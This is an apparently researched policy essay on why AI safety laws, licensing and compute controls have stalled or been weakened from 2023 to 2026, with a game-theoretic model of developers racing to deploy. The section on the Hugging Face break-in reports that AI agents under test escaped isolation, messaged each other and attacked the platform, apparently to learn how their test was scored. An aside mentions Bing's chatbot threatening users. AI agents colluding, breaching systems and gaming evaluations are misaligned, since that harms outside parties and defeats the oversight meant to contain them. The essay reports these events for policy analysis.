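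Tomorrow Together, a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*. They write for a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which wants stronger precautions, but they also say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. They are right to be cautious, because a group can choose races that its side is likely to win, and most of the Republicans whom the industry's super PACs backed lost in a year when Republicans did badly (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

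Supporting restrictions probably did candidates little harm. The 2026 results offer almost no evidence that voters punish politicians for putting obstacles in the way of AI. But these candidates were mostly offering lower electricity bills, and a candidate who asked voters to pay for safety might have done worse.

The missing price matters more for some precautions than for others. If a few large companies had to test their models before release, most voters would never be charged for it, so a survey that mentions no price may describe their eventual reaction fairly well. Such a survey would be a worse guide to how voters would react to a long halt to new AI. Nearly two-thirds of Americans in Fathom's survey used AI at least weekly, and people who are used to better versions every few months would notice if the improvements stopped.

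## Has public intolerance of costs held back AI licensing and compute controls?

Governments have asked hardly anyone outside the AI industry to pay for AI safety, so if public intolerance of costs has held back precautions, it is probably because politicians expected voters to object later. The history of each measure shows who would have paid, who opposed it and what reasons officials gave.

### A few pence per person

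Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, or roughly £1 per person. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could receive up to $10 million for 2026, about three cents per person. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about 24 cents per person a year. Other agencies fund some safety research, but the American centre's full $10 million would be a hundredth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's package would allow for AI.

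Few taxpayers would notice three cents, and the industry did not oppose the money. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 companies and other organisations in asking Congress to give the American institute a permanent legal basis. Congress did not do so before its term ended. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

Congress can spend heavily on technology when it sees a rival. In 2022 it approved more than $50 billion for US computer chip manufacturing and research, partly to compete with China. The small AI safety budgets seem to result from weak public demand, because politicians can expect as little credit for them as for flood defences.

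### California and New York

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Neither Congress nor any state has passed an AI licensing law.

California came fairly close to licensing in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. They would not have needed official permission to release a model, but the state could have sued them.

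Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, and most polls found that voters supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Some of those Democrats wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, in a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). They also warned about American competitiveness.

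Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not argue that Californians would refuse to bear the costs, and few of them would have noticed any.

Newsom's objection to the size threshold had some merit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report he requested when he vetoed the bill, points out that developers were learning to reach a given level of performance with less computing power.

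A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report safety risks. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest clause in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The deal removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

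### A European law, partly postponed

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU has delayed the law's separate rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, under a deal negotiators reached in May 2026. Those rules will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

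Businesses would have been the first to pay for the high-risk rules, and dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. Officials talked about competitiveness and paperwork, and there was no public revolt like the one against France's fuel tax.

### Congress and the states

In Congress, people who want AI rules disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

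In July 2026 Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), a narrower bill that they drew from a broader proposal. The act would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. Obernolte presented it as a way to protect Americans while keeping the country the world leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

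The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that this has made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell, for example, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. So part of the resistance to a federal law comes from people who want stricter rules.

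Republican leaders in Congress had other objections. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited a crowded timetable and said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI far more capable than humans, along with systems that show certain warning signs, and pause the development of advanced AI. Ordinary users would notice such a law, and few voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a temporary ban to safety standards. Public intolerance of the costs could therefore plausibly hold the bill back. But Congress has not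 voted on it, so its lack of progress is not evidence that the public has rejected it.

### Who has to prove the danger?

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Officials would first have to persuade a federal court.

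Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why safety advocates disliked this procedure. The court would not defer to the government or to independent evaluators. The draft would require it to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of releasing it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. The draft would also override the laws in California and New York, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

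Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe. This difference matters most for a threat that has not yet appeared, because whoever has the burden of proof will often lack evidence. The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet. It would allow the government to act against a danger that is about to occur, as in pre-emptive war, but not against a more distant one, as in preventive war.

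Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that escapes its developers' control. A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim writes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But a court could check the government's evidence without requiring the danger to be imminent.

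Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to rewrite the bill's language on state laws (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc 2026). *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold 2026) describes a company on the defensive. The episode shows how much a developer, even one that supports regulation, can influence the wording of a rule before voters hear about it.

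### Limits at home and limits abroad

Compute controls can restrict what companies train at home or which foreigners can use advanced chips. The United States has done very little to restrict domestic training. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the first months of the Korean War, to order companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. The order set no limit on training and cost voters nothing, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

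Export controls have been much stronger. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and chip companies have lost a lot of money as a result. When the government tightened the rules in April 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter. Few voters can have noticed this loss, though it was 450 times the annual budget of the American institute that tests AI.

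Biden tried to extend the controls to most of the world in his last week in office. The AI Diffusion Rule let 18 close allies buy chips freely and kept the restrictions on China and other adversaries. It capped sales to most other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland, Switzerland and India. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule, and several foreign governments objected. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

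A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 again targeted a named rival, China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting computing power abroad to use chips they could not import. The Business Times reports that one of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses this access entirely.

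The government can impose export controls more easily than domestic limits, partly because foreign buyers cannot vote in American elections. The president can also use existing export laws, so Congress does not have to pass a new one. Rivalry with China is a familiar reason for the public to accept the controls, and it makes opponents look as if they are helping China. By contrast, a limit on domestic training would hurt American companies, and its supporters would have to explain a danger that nobody has seen.

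The Diffusion Rule suggests that whether a control lasts depends more on whether it targets a named rival than on who pays for it. Foreign buyers would have borne much of this rule's cost too, but many of them were in friendly countries, and the rule was withdrawn. The comparison is imperfect because a new president took office between the two rules, and his view of Biden's policies may be enough to explain the withdrawal.

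Even the controls on China have loosened under pressure. In the summer of 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against the April restrictions, Trump agreed to let it sell the affected chips in return for 15% of the revenue. That December he said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip for a 25% share. These decisions followed talks with Nvidia and bargaining with China, not a change in the costs American voters would bear.

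Export controls are also not necessarily a precaution against AI disasters. A longer American lead could give companies time to test their models more carefully, but the November rule does not require them to do so. Rivalry with China makes export controls easier to adopt and domestic limits harder, as Johnson's warning about a moratorium illustrates.

### How much evidence is enough?

Newsom's appeal to evidence raised a problem common to all threats that have not yet appeared. A government that waits for proof that AI can kill many people may get it only from a disaster, but acting on predictions may burden companies and users for nothing.

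Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from collecting it. AI companies decide what to publish about their own systems. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. A good safety record can also make people too confident, as it did with engineers on the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

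They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with arguments that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once used to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who funds a sceptic, but it does not show that the sceptic is wrong. For example, sceptics would have been right about most recombinant DNA experiments.

Their practical proposal is stronger than the comparison with tobacco. They list 15 goals for rules that would help governments find and study risks, and they think governments should adopt such rules before settling the harder questions. Disclosure costs little compared with a ban, and a government can relax the rules if the evidence is reassuring.

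The California Report agrees with much of this, although Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by some of its authors. It argues that evidence includes experiments, simulations and history as well as past harm. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The report recommends disclosure, independent testing, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system, but it takes no position on any bill.

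The comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the case for early action, because physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. But the report also cites more direct evidence from after the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, which makes a duty to publish such tests more valuable.

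Since both camps support disclosure, they mainly disagree about when a government may forbid something. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible, but they admit that lawyers still dispute its exact content. The principle also gives legislatures little help in choosing between an audit and a ban, which differ greatly in what people would have to give up.

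Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, prefer to prepare society for powerful AI. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences that do not depend on making every model safe. They call for resilience and for reform of institutions such as drug regulators. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but object when the aim becomes preserving the status quo, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Two of them had laid the groundwork for this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

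Resilience has an advantage over limits on AI, because better defences against computer attacks or epidemics would be useful whoever caused them. However, taxpayers would probably fund much of it, while AI companies would initially pay for audits. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, and the record on disaster prevention and pandemic budgets helps explain why.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

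In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

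The incident got politicians' attention. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked colleagues to add rules on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act and to take up the bill in committee in September (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor when Saxena reported on them (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

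Besides the break-in, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, links this concern to the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha adds that safety fears have dominated the debate about once a year since 2023, so this wave may pass too.

Trump called the danger a "hoax" in September. In early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, but later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". California acted faster than Congress and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

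The Hugging Face break-in could still lead to a federal law. Congress took about eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, and about three after the thalidomide story broke. Only about four months passed between the break-in and the end of November, and an election took up part of that time. The break-in killed nobody, which makes it a much weaker focusing event than either drug disaster.

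### Why a warning may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that even a serious warning would slow developers down. The model has two rivals who are already racing to deploy a very powerful AI. If the winner's system goes wrong, both suffer. In the simplest version, the loser gets nothing if it goes right:

payoff for the first = chance of success × prize − chance of disaster × harm − cost of deploying

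payoff for the second = − chance of disaster × harm

Suppose the prize is 100, deploying costs 10, the chance of success is 60%, and failure does 200 of harm to each side. The first to deploy can expect to lose 30, and the second can expect to lose 80. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If they believe a warning that the harm would be 2,000, the expected losses rise to 750 and 800. Being first is still better by 50, so the incentive to deploy first is unchanged.

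A penalty that only the first developer pays does change the result. In this example, a developer would rather be second if being first meant paying more than 125 whenever its system caused a disaster. Sharing the prize also works if the second developer receives more than about 42% of it. Tan suggests collecting the penalty as a deposit before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an extinction.

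The model is too pessimistic about warnings in one respect, because a warning might change developers' view of the chance of success as well as the size of the harm. In the example, they would stop wanting to be first if they thought that chance was below 10%. But Tan notes that a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's may speed up after a warning.

The model also assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. In 2025 work that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that both sides may hold back if they decide before the race begins and fear a disaster more than they value winning.

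Tan's model does not include voters, but they could change its payoffs by electing a government that imposes penalties. California's lawsuit might have a similar effect if it succeeds, because only OpenAI, and not its competitors, would have to pay.

### Which limit fits the record?

| Measure | Who would pay first | What stopped or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Taxpayers, at most about £1 a year each | Little demand and, in the United States, new priorities |
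| SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Industry opposition and the governor's objections |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | Negotiation with the governor |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Businesses that make or use AI | Business pressure and late standards |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Dispute over state laws, and fear of falling behind China |
| Reports on large training runs | The largest developers | A new president |
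| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip companies and foreign buyers | Industry and foreign objections, and a new president |
| Ban on superintelligence | Developers, then all users | No vote so far |

Institutions and organised interests best explain this record. The clearest case is the veto of SB 1047, a bill that most voters supported in polls and the legislature passed, but that the industry and the governor did not support. Lundgren and Tallberg also found strong preferences for safety in Britain, Germany and the United States, yet the laws in these countries differ. Germany is bound by the EU's rules for powerful models, while the United States has no comparable federal law and Britain has still not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024.

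Industry lobbying cannot explain everything. Companies supported a permanent American safety institute but did not get one, and Anthropic supports some regulation. Congress would be divided over state law even without lobbyists. Some officials sincerely believe that strict rules would give China an advantage. Companies that oppose the rules repeat this argument, which makes it hard to tell how much of its influence comes from them. Voters seem to find it less persuasive than Johnson does, since most of those in Change Research's survey preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

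The evidence that leaders misjudge voters is thinner. Baldwin openly blamed the electorate for Britain's slow rearmament, but Newsom and Johnson gave other reasons. Politicians may not admit that they fear voters, so their speeches cannot show whether they do. Researchers could ask legislators to estimate support for particular AI rules in their districts and compare the answers with polls, as Anderson and colleagues did for disaster preparedness.

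Public opinion still matters, because voters have rarely punished politicians for doing nothing about AI. A governor asked to weaken a safety bill can expect angry companies if he refuses and little trouble from voters if he agrees. Voters' demand for AI rules is weak, and asking them to give up less would not strengthen it, because they already give up almost nothing. Only a measure as strict as a long pause would test how much they are willing to sacrifice.
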